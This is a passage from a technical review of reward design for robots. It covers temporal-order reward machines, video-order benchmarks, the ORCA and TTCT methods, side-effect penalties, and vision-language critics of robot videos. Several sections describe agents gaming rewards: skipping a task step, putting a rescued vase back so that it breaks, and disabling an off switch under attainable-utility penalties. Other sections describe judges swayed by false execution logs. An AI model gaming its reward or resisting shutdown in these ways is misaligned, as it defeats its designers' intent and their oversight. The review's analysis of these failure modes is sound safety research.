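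A machine that counts touches has to count only changes from "not touching" to "touching", because if it added one for every frame with contact, it would reach the limit within a fraction of a second. This makes the count sensitive to flickering labels. Suppose the robot touches the vase three times for two seconds each, filmed at 15 frames per second, and the labelling function misses contact in 2% of frames at random. Each miss in the middle of a touch splits it in two. The chance of no misses in the 84 frames that aren't the first or last of a touch is $0.98^{84} \approx 18\%$, so about 82% of the time the machine counts at least four touches. The designer can make the machine end a touch only after, say, five frames in a row without contact, but then it counts two taps in quick succession as one.

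The robot's policy, like the reward, needs a memory of what happened earlier. When the robot is in front of the case, a policy that acts only on the current image can't tell whether the robot has been to the switch. *SeqVLA* (2025) describes this problem in robots that handle food. A partly filled container looks much like a nearly full one, so policies based on vision and language may struggle to do the steps in the right order. *SeqVLA* therefore trains the policy to recognise when each step is complete.

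### Can models tell the order from a video?

A reward machine needs someone to define the relevant facts and a program to recognise them. It would be simpler to show a model the whole video and ask whether the robot did everything in the right order. *ViSTa Dataset* (Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with more than 4,000 videos, most from a simulated home and the rest from the real world and the game Minecraft. Each video contains one to eight actions. A model scored how well several descriptions fit each video, and the researchers took the highest-scoring one as its answer.

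The permutation problems are the most relevant part. All videos in such a problem contain the same actions in different orders. For example, in one video someone puts a fork in a sink, turns on the water and picks up the fork, and in another they pick up the fork, put it back and then turn on the water. CLIP can't solve these problems because it averages the frames, which discards their order. ViCLIP can in principle, but both scored barely above a baseline that always picks the most common answer. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, did well with up to four actions, but its score then fell to about half its starting level with eight actions. It received 16 frames per video, or about two per action in the longest videos, so missing frames may explain part of the decline.

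All three models did better on problems where the candidate descriptions also differed in their actions or objects, and even CLIP often found the right description. Order matters little in many other video tests, as in Kinetics-400. According to *What Happens When* (2025), two sizes of the model LLaVA-OneVision kept over 82% of their accuracy on nine common video benchmarks when the video frames were shuffled.

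Models that score videos have the same weakness. In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) cut computer-generated clips into six segments, rearranged them so that none stayed in place, and checked whether a reward model preferred the original. People always preferred the original, but the best of nine reward models scored 60.8%, and six scored no better than the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4.1, a general model from 2025, scored 58.9%. Giving the models more frames raised accuracy by only 1.5 points on average. These reward models judge the quality of generated videos, not the work of robots, but the test is easy because rearranging the segments creates visible jumps as well as a wrong order.

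The newest large models do much better. *EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two actions came first in videos of people handling objects, and whether they recognize when the frames don't show the order. It includes several small sets of frames for each of 579 episodes. In one episode, somebody opens a notebook and turns on a lamp. One set of four frames shows the notebook open while the lamp is still off, so the notebook was opened first. Another set of four shows only the beginning, before either action, and the end, after both. The models had instructions to answer "unclear" unless the images established the order.

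| Model | Correct if the frames show the order | Correct if they don't | All eight questions on an episode correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.7% | 96.9% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.8% | 91.3% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning first | 95.0% | 83.3% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, answering directly | 77.0% | 69.5% | 33.0% |
| MiniCPM-V4.7 | 93.9% | 21.6% | 19.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 81.3% | 0.9% | 3.1% |

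The top two models are closed commercial systems, and the others have openly available weights. ViSTa's pessimistic conclusion is out of date for the best models when the task has two actions that the frames show clearly. Feng and colleagues didn't test longer sequences or counts, so their results don't show how these models would do with eight actions or with a limit of three touches.

The middle column matters most for safety. MiniCPM-V4.7 is almost as good as the closed models when the frames show the order, but when they don't, it usually gives one anyway. If it judged the repair, it might approve a robot that had opened the case with the power on. Most open models withheld an answer mainly when the frames showed neither action. When the frames showed one of the two, they tended to give an order, and many put the visible action first more often than it actually came first. So if the sampled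 frames show the robot at the switch but not at the case, such a model would tend to report that the robot followed the rule.

Touches are especially easy to miss because touching or lifting an object rarely leaves a lasting change. A lamp that is turned on, by contrast, stays lit, so a later frame still shows that it happened. In the frame sets that left out the middle of the episode, 87% of touches and lifts had no evidence, compared with 14% to 25% of other kinds of action. A judge that has to count touches therefore needs frames taken close together, however well it reasons about the frames it gets.

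### Following a demonstration in order

A demonstration video already contains the right order, so a designer might hope to enforce it by rewarding the robot for matching the demonstration frame by frame. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, explain why common ways of doing so fail. Optimal transport, a popular one, looks for the cheapest way to pair up the frames of the two videos. Let $d(o_t, \tilde o_j)$ be the distance between the embeddings of the robot's frame $t$ and demonstration frame $j$, and let $\mu_{t,j}$ be the weight of that pair. The method minimises

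$$\sum_{t}\sum_{j} \mu_{t,j}\, d(o_t, \tilde o_j)$$

where every frame of the robot's video has the same total weight, and so does every frame of the demonstration. Changing the order of the robot's frames only changes the order of the rows of $\mu$, and the minimum stays the same. A robot that visits all the right places in reverse therefore gets full reward.

Two stricter methods have other problems. Dynamic time warping prevents the pairing from going backwards in time, but it can pair any number of the robot's frames with the same demonstration frame, so the robot can wait at an early step until the last few frames and still get a high reward. TemporalOT pairs only frames from about the same time in both videos, which works badly if the demonstrator paused or hurried.

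Huey and colleagues propose a reward called ORCA, short for ordered coverage alignment. It treats every demonstration frame as a subgoal. The closeness of the robot's frame $t$ to subgoal $j$ is

$$P_{t,j} = e^{-\lambda d(o_t, \tilde o_j)}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how quickly it falls with distance, and ORCA interprets it as the probability that the robot is at the subgoal. The coverage $C_{t,j}$ is the probability that the robot has reached subgoals 1 to $j$ in the right order by time $t$:

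$$C_{t,j} = \max\big\{C_{t-1,j},\; C_{t,j-1}\,P_{t,j}\big\}$$

The first term keeps the credit the robot has already earned. The second gives credit for being at subgoal $j$ now, multiplied by how well the robot has covered the earlier subgoals. With $\tilde T$ subgoals, the reward at time $t$ is $C_{t,\tilde T-1}\,P_{t,\tilde T}$, so the robot has to stay at the last subgoal to keep earning reward.

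The repair might have three subgoals: pulling the switch, opening the case and replacing a part. Closeness would be 0.9 for the subgoal the robot is at and 0.1 for the others.

| What the robot does | ORCA reward at the last frame |
|---|---|
| Switch, case, part | 0.73 |
| Case, switch, part | 0.08 |
| Case, switch, case again, part | 0.73 |

In the second row, the robot opens the case when its coverage of the switch is only 0.1, so it gets almost no credit for the case. Going to the switch afterwards doesn't recover that credit. Optimal transport would give the robots in the first two rows the same reward.

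Huey and colleagues prove two propositions about ORCA. First, if two executions differ only in whether they reached the previous subgoal before the current one, the one that did gets a higher reward. Second, if two executions are identical until one moves closer to the next subgoal than ever before and the other stays still, the one that moves gets a higher reward.

The third row shows an error that these propositions allow. The robot opens the case with the power on, notices the mistake, turns off the power and opens the case again. ORCA gives it full reward, apart from the time it lost, because the right order did occur somewhere in the execution. This is sensible for assembling furniture but not for an electrical repair, where opening the case with the power on was already dangerous. The reward machine in the earlier table would end the episode when the robot first opened the case.

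ORCA can also give a robot more reward for skipping a step. Suppose the switch looks so much like its surroundings that a robot walking past gets a closeness of 0.6 without touching it. The final reward is then 0.49 per step instead of 0.73. But if the episode has 20 steps and the robot finishes after 6 instead of 12, it collects 0.49 for 14 steps, or 6.8, compared with 5.8 for doing the task properly. Huey and colleagues saw this in a simulated task where a robot arm was supposed to grasp a stick and push a bottle with it. The arm started near the stick, so it got partial credit for the early subgoals, and it learned to push the bottle without the stick. When they trained it first with TemporalOT, which makes the robot spend equal time on every subgoal, it learned to use the stick.

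On ten simulated robot-arm tasks with demonstrations of uneven speed, ORCA reached an average of 0.50 of the expert's return, against 0.11 for the best frame-matching method. A simple program that marked subgoals as done once the robot came close enough reached 0.16. On four tasks with a simulated humanoid, ORCA's average return was 43.3, against 6.55 for TemporalOT, and it rose to 62.9 without the preliminary training. These results are good evidence that ORCA handles differences in timing. They are weaker evidence about rules of order that a robot could physically break, such as turning off the power before opening a case, because in tasks like opening a door by its handle the robot can hardly succeed in the wrong order.

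ORCA also depends on the encoder, as Huey and colleagues acknowledge. When ORCA failed, the arm often copied the general movement but missed details such as lining up the gripper with the object. One possible remedy is to train the encoder on the order of frames. *Provable Ordering and Continuity in Vision-Language Pretraining for Generalizable Embodied Agents* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) teaches an encoder that frames further apart in time should differ more in how well they fit the instruction. But the loss uses only the size of these differences and the number of frames in between, and neither changes when the video runs backwards. So the encoder learns which frames lie between which others, but this training doesn't teach it whether the lid is going on or coming off.

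### Embedding a worded limit and a whole execution

A prohibition is easier to state in words than to show in a demonstration. In *From Text to Trajectory*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model called TTCT to recognise when an execution breaks a limit such as "Do not cross lava more than five times" or "After stepping through the water, your shoes can't touch the lava". One network turns the sentence into an embedding $L$, and another turns everything the agent has observed and done up to step $t$ into an embedding $H_t$. A high similarity between the two means that the agent has broken the limit, whereas a high value is good in the goal scores described so far.

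Each training example pairs an execution, which ends at the step $T$ where the agent breaks a limit, with the sentence that describes that limit. A contrastive loss, like the one used to train CLIP, pulls $H_T$ towards the sentences the execution violates and away from the others in the batch. The loss allows an execution to match several sentences, because an agent that steps on lava after water breaks both "don't touch lava" and "don't touch lava after water".

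This alone would not teach the model when the violation happened. A second loss, the within-trajectory loss, compares the steps of a single execution. With $\text{sim}_t$ for the similarity of $H_t$ and $L$, it is

$$p_t = \frac{\exp(\text{sim}_t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{T}\exp(\text{sim}_k)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{within}} = -\frac{1}{T}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log(1-p_t) + \log p_T\right)$$

It is small only if the similarity is low at every step before the violation and jumps when the violation occurs. For "no more than five times", the embedding therefore has to keep some kind of count.

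In a separate test, TTCT detected 98% of violations, and about 81% of its alarms were correct. Its accuracy dropped slightly for long executions, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of capturing a whole execution in one embedding. A reward machine's counter doesn't have this problem, because storing a count of four is no harder after a thousand steps than after ten.

A cost that arrives only when the agent breaks the limit has the same drawback as RoboCLIP's single reward at the end. If stepping on grass is fatal only after touching lava, the agent has to discover that touching the lava created the danger. TTCT therefore also spreads a cost over the earlier steps. One small network predicts a total cost $\hat C$ from the sentence, and another predicts a cost $\hat c_t$ for each step before the violation, with more weight on steps whose history resembles the sentence. Training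 minimises

$$\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\hat c_t - \hat C\right)^2$$

Both quantities in this loss are predictions, so neither measures how dangerous a step really was. The embeddings provide the connection to danger. In one example with the rule about lava and grass, the cost was low for steps on grass before the lava and higher for steps on lava, then rose gradually as the agent approached the grass again.

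Dong and colleagues trained agents with three standard algorithms for learning under a limit on violations. The agents collected objects on a grid or steered a simulated robot to a goal. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agents broke the rule. The hand-written cost comes from a program that checks each rule exactly.

| Task and algorithm | Hand-written cost | TTCT | TTCT without spreading |
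|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 61% | 28% | 56% |
| Grid, CPPO-PID | 40% | 28% | 52% |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 58% | 48% | 43% |
| Navigation, PPO-Lagrangian | 26% | 19% | 35% |
| Navigation, CPPO-PID | 35% | 11% | 29% |
| Navigation, FOCOPS | 41% | 10% | 23% |

With TTCT's learned costs, agents broke the rules up to four times less often than with the exact, hand-written cost, and they collected about as much reward or more. The last column suggests that most of this advantage comes from earlier feedback rather than from capturing the rules more accurately. Without spreading the cost over the steps, TTCT does better than the hand-written cost in four cases and worse in two. A hand-written cost spread in a similar way would be a stronger baseline.

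Even the best of these agents broke its rule in one episode out of ten, which is far too often for opening live electrical equipment. TTCT also didn't remove hand-written programs entirely, because Dong and colleagues wrote one that analysed recorded executions and filled in templates to produce the training sentences.

Most importantly for robots, TTCT reads lists of numbers that describe the agent's state and actions, rather than video. On the grid, these numbers directly identify which tiles are lava, water or grass, so TTCT never has to recognise anything in an image.

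### Keeping the memory outside the vision model

*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a version for images, but without embedding the whole execution. A language model converts the task description into a reward machine, and a vision-language model serves as the labelling function by identifying which facts hold in each image. The reward machine keeps track of what has happened, so the vision-language model never has to work out the order of events.

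One reason to track order separately from scoring images is that a model scoring a sequence may give a later image a higher score simply because it comes later. Training can encourage this bias. Liang and colleagues point out that many robot reward models learn to use time as a stand-in for progress, which is reasonable only for successful demonstrations. Some methods counter the bias by shuffling the frames before scoring them, or by training on clips with repeated and reversed segments. But shuffling also removes the order information that a rule such as "power off first" needs. A reward machine can supply that information separately.

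Labels from a vision model are sometimes wrong, so Parac and colleagues replace the machine's definite memory with probabilities. Suppose the machine is certain that the power is on, and the vision model reports that the robot has just pulled the switch down. Suppose also that this is true in 10% of such frames, and that the model reports it in 90% of the frames where it is true and 5% of those where it isn't. The probability that the power is now off is

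$$\frac{0.1 \cdot 0.9}{0.1 \cdot 0.9 + 0.9 \cdot 0.05} \approx 0.67$$

The reward is the change in the expected total reward the machine has given so far, so a doubtful label earns only part of the full reward. The policy receives the same probabilities along with the image. Someone has to label some executions correctly to estimate the error rates. The update also treats errors in different frames as independent. If a shadow makes the switch appear to be down, ten frames of the same shadow count as ten pieces of evidence, and the machine assigns a high probability to the power being off.

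Parac and colleagues tested the method on grid-world navigation, robotic manipulation and collecting objects in a 3D environment. In all three, it had higher success rates than other rewards based on vision-language models. Running the vision-language model on every step took too much computation when the robot was learning by trial and error, so they trained a smaller classifier on the model's labels for that setting.

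One of their safeguards against wrong labels could hide a violation when the task includes a prohibition. The language model also writes physical preconditions into the machine. If a drawer has to be unlocked before it can open, the machine ignores the vision model's report that a locked drawer is open, because the report must be wrong. But a robot can open a device's case with the power on. If the language model mistook "turn off the power before opening the case" for a physical precondition, the machine would treat a real violation as a labelling error.

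## Side effects nobody listed in advance

A reward machine can record that the power is on, and a forbidden picture can mark contact between a lid and a bowl, but somebody has to think of the switch and the bowl first. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that gets reward only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase in its way. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for knocking it over. But the robot could also damage the walls or short out an electrical socket, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could identify and penalise every such disruption. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, calls such lists of penalties labour-intensive and brittle. Specifying forbidden states with pictures is especially laborious, because each state needs its own recorded violations to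 calibrate the threshold.

A list can also forbid too much. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot fetching something from a bed may touch the mattress harmlessly, and that in a crowded space it may have to move some objects to reach others. The researchers studied BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of simulated household chores whose standard score depends only on the final states of the target objects. Their own scores also penalize dropping or tipping objects, but only those that belong to the task, because the researchers found it too difficult to account for every hazard in a home.

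Telling the robot to be careful doesn't replace the list either. In *SafeStage*, Luo and colleagues found that adding a general safety reminder to the instructions helped only slightly. With a warning written for the specific scenario, fewer executions succeeded safely than before, and 73% of the successes were still unsafe.

Researchers have tried two ways to handle side effects without listing them in advance. One penalises the robot for any change it makes to its surroundings. The other has a model with broad knowledge watch the video and name anything that looks wrong.

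### Penalising change itself

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward at every step:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ weights the penalty. The robot can trade this penalty against the reward, so breaking eggs is worth it if an omelette earns a large reward, but breaking a vase to save a few steps isn't. A strict constraint against irreversible changes would rule out the omelette.

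Amodei and colleagues noted that the obvious baseline, the starting state, makes a robot resist changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues later demonstrated this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a customer. The robot's only task was to reach a certain square. With two of the three measures they tested, it also took the dish off the belt, because nothing could restore the starting state once the customer had eaten the sushi.

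An inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in this baseline too. But the baseline causes a problem when the robot's task is to save a vase that will break when it reaches the end of a belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so the intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode. To remove the deviation, the robot puts the vase back after receiving its reward for taking it off the belt, and lets it break.

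*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids this with a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The robot receives a penalty for saving the vase at most once, when it also receives the reward, and gains nothing by putting the vase back.

### Measuring the size of a change

A simple measure of deviation is how hard it is to return to the baseline. Let $N$ be the number of steps the robot needs to get from state $x$ to state $y$. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of $y$ from $x$ as

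$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N}\big]$$

where $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. The unreachability penalty is $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$. It reaches its maximum as soon as the robot can't return, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one.

Relative reachability instead averages over all states $s$ how much harder each has become to reach:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

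In one test, a robot had to push a box out of its way, either to the side or into a corner from which the robot could never retrieve it. The robot can't exactly restore the starting state after either push, so the unreachability penalty didn't favour either one. Relative reachability penalised the corner push more, because that push cuts off every state in which the box is somewhere else.

Turner and colleagues generalise the idea from states to goals. They give the robot a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_i$, which it never has to pursue. Let $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ be the most reward it could still collect under $R_i$ after taking action $a$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. Attainable utility preservation uses the reward

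$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose a robot that does nothing could still collect 10 under one auxiliary reward and 6 under another. Breaking a vase would lower the first to 4 and leave the second unchanged. That change of 6, divided by the original total of 16, is 0.375. Multiplying it by $\lambda = 0.67$, the default value Turner and colleagues used, gives a penalty of about 0.25, so the robot breaks the vase only if doing so gains it more than that.

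The auxiliary rewards don't have to involve vases. Turner and colleagues drew them at random and found that five were enough to discourage side effects, because an action that ruins the prospects for one goal tends to ruin them for many. However, they obtained this result in tiny grid worlds, where a random reward gives every possible state its own number. A random reward computed from a camera image's embedding would not depend on the vase if the encoder left the vase out of the embedding.

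The formula counts gains in ability as well as losses. If it counted only losses, a robot could disable its off switch without penalty, since a robot that stays on can achieve more. Even the full formula has trouble with delayed effects. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step the robot stays on, and the robot can prevent a shutdown either now or one step later. With a discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the robot can still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling it now is therefore 1 instead of 250, before scaling. The remedy is to predict what would follow if the robot did nothing for several more steps after each option, and compare the results.

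Krakovna and colleagues found that combining the stepwise baseline with either relative reachability or attainable utility prevented all three kinds of bad behaviour in their grid worlds: taking the sushi, returning the vase to the belt, and pushing the box into the corner. They chose the best $\beta$ separately for each environment and call the results a proof of concept.

### The vase that is broken and replaced

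Suppose a robot breaks a vase in step 3 of a ten-step task and puts an identical one in its place in step 7. Nothing else in the room changes. Let the deviation be 1 whenever the condition of the vase differs from the baseline, and 0 otherwise. The total penalty depends on what the program compares:

| Comparison | Vase untouched | Broken and replaced | Broken and left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state with the start | 0 | 0 | 1 |
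| Every state with the start | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Every action with doing nothing, losses only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Every action with doing nothing, all changes | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Comparing only the end states misses the accident, even though broken glass lay on the floor for four steps and somebody could have stepped on it. Comparing every state with the start detects the accident and also gives the robot a reason to replace the vase quickly. In a busier room, however, the same comparison would make the robot interfere with the sushi.

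Stepwise comparisons penalise the robot for breaking a vase when it breaks. If they count only losses, the robot gains nothing by replacing the vase. If they count all changes, replacing it adds another penalty, so the robot does best to leave the pieces where they are. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising every difference can hinder desirable changes.

The table also assumes a measure that responds directly to the condition of the vase. Reachability may not change when the vase breaks, even if the program checks it at every step. If the robot can always fetch an identical vase, it can still reach every state it could reach before, so without discounting the penalty is zero. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$ and a replacement that takes ten steps, the reachability of each state with an intact vase is multiplied by $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$. The penalty is then about a tenth of what it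 would be for an irreplaceable vase.

The robot that knocked the bowl with the lid would receive an even smaller penalty, because the bowl settles by itself. These penalties are meant to preserve what the robot can still do afterwards, but a knock or a splash of hot water can do harm without removing any of those options. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) includes a simulated robot that lifts a pot successfully while its arm spends much of the movement in a hot zone. The heat may affect the arm, but nothing else in the room changes. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) includes one execution in which the contact force exceeds its limit for less than one control step, and another in which the robot displaces an object that stays displaced until the end. Comparing the first and last frames could reveal the displaced object but not the spike in force.

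Choosing a baseline is also difficult when a goal covers a whole video. The program can easily compare each frame with the first one, but the robot's own arm would account for most of the difference. Amodei and colleagues also warn that the choice of representation could determine whether a room with a spinning fan counts as constant or as constantly changing. A stepwise comparison requires a world model to predict what the room would look like if the robot had done nothing instead of its last action, because no camera records that. Krakovna and colleagues instead used a perfect simulator and computed reachability between all pairs of states. Ten objects that can each be in 100 places make $10^{20}$ states, so they suggest using a smaller set of representative states in practice.

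Doing nothing can also cause harm, which is a problem when a robot's side effects are measured against that baseline. Letting go of the controls on a winding road leads to a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so a robot driver would not be penalized for spilling it. Similarly, if a robot's gripper opens when the power fails, the baseline for carrying a glass is a broken glass, so the robot can break it without penalty.

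*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method of Turner and colleagues by allowing arbitrary scoring functions in place of the auxiliary values and adjusting $\lambda$ during operation, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This removes some of the guesswork in setting the penalty's weight. But the guarantee depends on correctly judging which outcomes were undesirable, so a person or system still has to notice side effects such as the broken vase.

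### Asking a model to name the faults

People are good at noticing side effects that nobody listed in advance. Rasouli and colleagues had eight robotics experts watch 500 recordings to find out why robots failed at household chores. Guan and colleagues tested whether GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, could also notice when a robot reached its goal in an undesirable way.

The test set contains 175 videos of 51 household tasks, arranged into 114 cases. Each case has two videos that show the same fault and one that doesn't, along with the instruction, a list of the faults and a written account of what happens. For safety, people performed most of the tasks with a hand-held grabber that resembles a robot's gripper. GPT-4V received up to 30 frames from each video and was asked to describe any undesirable behaviour, without a list of faults to look for.

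| Result | GPT-4V alone | With perfect feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Listed faults that it named (recall) | 69.4% | 62.8% |
| Criticisms that were correct (precision) | 62.2% | 98.0% |
| Flawed videos that it criticised | 93.0% | 78.1% |
| Faultless videos that it left uncriticised | 6.1% | 98.2% |

GPT-4V named more than two thirds of the faults without a list, which is impressive. However, it also found fault with nearly every faultless video, so its criticism was almost no evidence that anything was wrong.

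Guan and colleagues sorted GPT-4V's errors by type. Of its 262 criticisms, 116 mentioned something that didn't happen in the video (a visual grounding error). Errors about the cause of a fault were much rarer. GPT-4V objected to something harmless in the circumstances in only two cases. In one, a robot released scissors above a table when the person already had a firm hold of them. Even when GPT-4V correctly identified a fault, it gave a cause that a robot could act on in only 69% of cases.

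GPT-4 mainly had trouble seeing what happened in the video. When it read a written account instead, it located and explained the fault in 110 of the 114 cases. This result somewhat overstates its judgment, because the person writing the account had already picked out the events that mattered.

For the right-hand column of the table, people checked every event that GPT-4V had mentioned and told it which ones hadn't occurred. It usually deleted those criticisms. The 98% therefore shows that GPT-4V rarely objects to a real event without good reason. It doesn't show that any automatic system reaches this precision, because the checks in this experiment were perfect by design. Guan and colleagues propose using specialised detectors, depth cameras or microphones for the checking.

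The original precision corresponds to 163 correct criticisms and 99 wrong ones. For a rough estimate, suppose that all the wrong ones mention invented events, and that an automatic checker confirms 20% of invented events and rejects 20% of real ones. About 130 correct and 20 wrong criticisms would remain, raising precision to 87% but lowering recall to about 56%. The checker could not recover faults that GPT-4V never mentioned. If GPT-4V invented two faults in a faultless video, at least one would survive the check 36% of the time.

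Guan and colleagues also used the criticisms to repair a real robot's behaviour in five household scenarios. A language model wrote a program that called ready-made robot movements, the robot ran it, and GPT-4V commented on the video. The language model then revised the program, and the cycle was meant to repeat until GPT-4V found no more faults. GPT-4V caught various faults, but the repair sometimes failed. When the robot took a spoon out of a jar of pasta sauce, GPT-4V correctly reported that sauce had dripped on the counter. It didn't mention that the robot should have let the spoon drip over the jar first, so the revised program just moved the dripping spoon along a different path. The cycle also has no clear stopping point if the critic criticises nearly everything.

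### Newer critics

Models have become better at judging robot videos since Guan and colleagues ran their tests in January 2024, but *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) found only a modest improvement. It tested 13 models on whether a robot had succeeded in each of 2,197 attempts. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a balanced accuracy of 0.69, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had 0.77, where guessing would give 0.50. Models did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, but scored close to chance when it depended on whether two parts had made contact. None exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks. All five models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than Gemini 3 Flash. Cropping the video to the relevant region raised the best model's accuracy by about two points.

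When the evidence was ambiguous, these models tended to report success, whereas GPT-4V had tended to report faults. Much of this difference may come from how the question was worded. Models tend to report faults when asked to find them, and may mistake something that looks like success for the real thing when asked whether a task succeeded.

*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent results. It had models judge single robot actions from frames taken before and after each one. On 400 actions labelled by people, GPT-6 Astra judged the outcome correctly 79% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 78%. Always answering "failed" would have scored 66%, the share of actions that had failed. The models beat guessing by more when they had to name the cause of a failure, such as a poor grasp or an unintended collision. GPT-6 Astra named 81% of these causes correctly and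 Claude Fable 5.2 named 73%.

But the models also received a sentence stating what each action was for. Without that sentence, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell to about 25% on both questions, mostly because the model answered that it couldn't tell. The critic also chose from a fixed set of causes and judged each action against its stated purpose, so a robot that picks up the right cup but knocks over a glass on the way might pass. Du and colleagues' results are good evidence that current models can recognise physical mistakes, but weaker evidence that they would notice a side effect nobody had asked about.

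Models still report events that did not happen. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), models had to determine why robots succeeded or failed, and the best model averaged 52%. When the gripper had touched nothing, models often reported that it had made contact and tried to grasp something. Gemini 3.1 did so more than half the time.

Open-ended warnings during an execution also have to come at the right moment. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 438 simulated or generated videos of household robots heading for an accident. Claude Opus 4.1 raised an alarm in 94% of them and GPT-5.1 in 75%, but many alarms came before anything dangerous was visible. Claude raised an alarm between the first sign of danger and the impact in only 24% of the videos, and GPT-5.1 in 33%. Every video contained a hazard, so a program that always raised an alarm would have detected 100% of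 them. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Some recent systems resemble the checking step that Guan and colleagues proposed. RoboGaze, by Liang and colleagues, sends segments of generated robot videos to specialised models that identify failures and when they occur. A report such as "the gripper touched the glass at 4.2 seconds" is much easier to verify than a general complaint. *VISOR* (2026) uses a model to assess the correctness and quality of a robot's behaviour and estimate its own uncertainty, so a person could check the doubtful cases.

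The checks would have to be accurate, because some models give text more weight than images. In *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (2026), a robot arm never took the pen it was supposed to receive. A Qwen model recognised this from the frames, but changed its verdict when a false log entry recorded a successful handover. Such entries hardly affected the study's GPT and Claude models on single clips. A faulty contact detector could mislead a Qwen critic in the same way.

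### Which changes does a demonstration allow?

A demonstration video does not settle what the robot may change. Suppose someone demonstrates the lid task and pushes a napkin aside on the way. The video shows that the napkin moved, but not whether the robot must move it, may move it or should leave it alone. If robots were scored on resemblance to the demonstration, one that left the napkin in place would score slightly lower.

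The video is even less informative about changes that didn't occur. The demonstrator may have steered around a vase, or the vase may just not have been in the way. More demonstrations help only slowly. If people move the napkin in 5% of demonstrations, the chance that none of 20 shows it is $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$. In those cases the videos contain the same evidence against moving the napkin as against breaking the vase, because neither ever happened. To tell the two apart, the robot needs information about napkins and vases that isn't in the videos.

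Amodei and colleagues argue that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to be bad than good. This is a reason to be suspicious of any change that no demonstration shows. They also suggest learning a penalty for side effects across many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Videos of a thousand different chores, in which people walk past vases and never break one, would be much better evidence that a robot should not break vases than 20 videos of the same chore. Krakovna and colleagues, however, think it is unclear how well a robot can learn a general rule against side effects from demonstrations or feedback, and expect this to depend on how diverse the settings are.

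Models also seem to learn little about bad behaviour from good examples alone. Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, trained a model to decide which of two frames showed more progress. Training only on successful attempts, rather than on both successes and failures, lowered its accuracy by 26% on pairs that contrasted a success with a failure. These were failures at the task rather than side effects, but the same difficulty should apply to side effects, because people demonstrating a task rarely make a robot's mistakes. Tian and colleagues likewise found that examples of bad behaviour brought a reward model's scores closer to human preferences.

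A critic with broad knowledge could fill in some of what the demonstration leaves out. It could look for changes that occur only in the robot's video and judge whether each one matters, ignoring a moved napkin but flagging a broken vase. GPT-4V was already good at part of this. When Guan and colleagues showed it a flawed and a faultless video of the same task, it preferred the faultless one 96% of the time. But when both videos were faultless, it still called one of them flawed and invented a reason, so it could have criticized a robot that had copied the demonstration perfectly.

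## How well current robot reward models judge manner

A critic such as GPT-4V describes faults in words, but most reward models return numbers, often one for every frame, which a training program can use directly. To judge manner, such a model would have to give a lower score when the lid hits the bowl, and the most common test of reward models can't show whether it does.

### A test that a clock passes

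The test takes videos of successful demonstrations and checks whether later frames get higher scores. If a model gives frame $t$ the score $r_t$, its value-order correlation is

$$\text{VOC} = \text{corr}\big((1, 2, \dots, T),\; (r_1, r_2, \dots, r_T)\big)$$

averaged over the videos. A score that rises steadily from start to finish gets the maximum of 1. Tian and colleagues object that a robot can make steady progress and still topple a bowl on the way.

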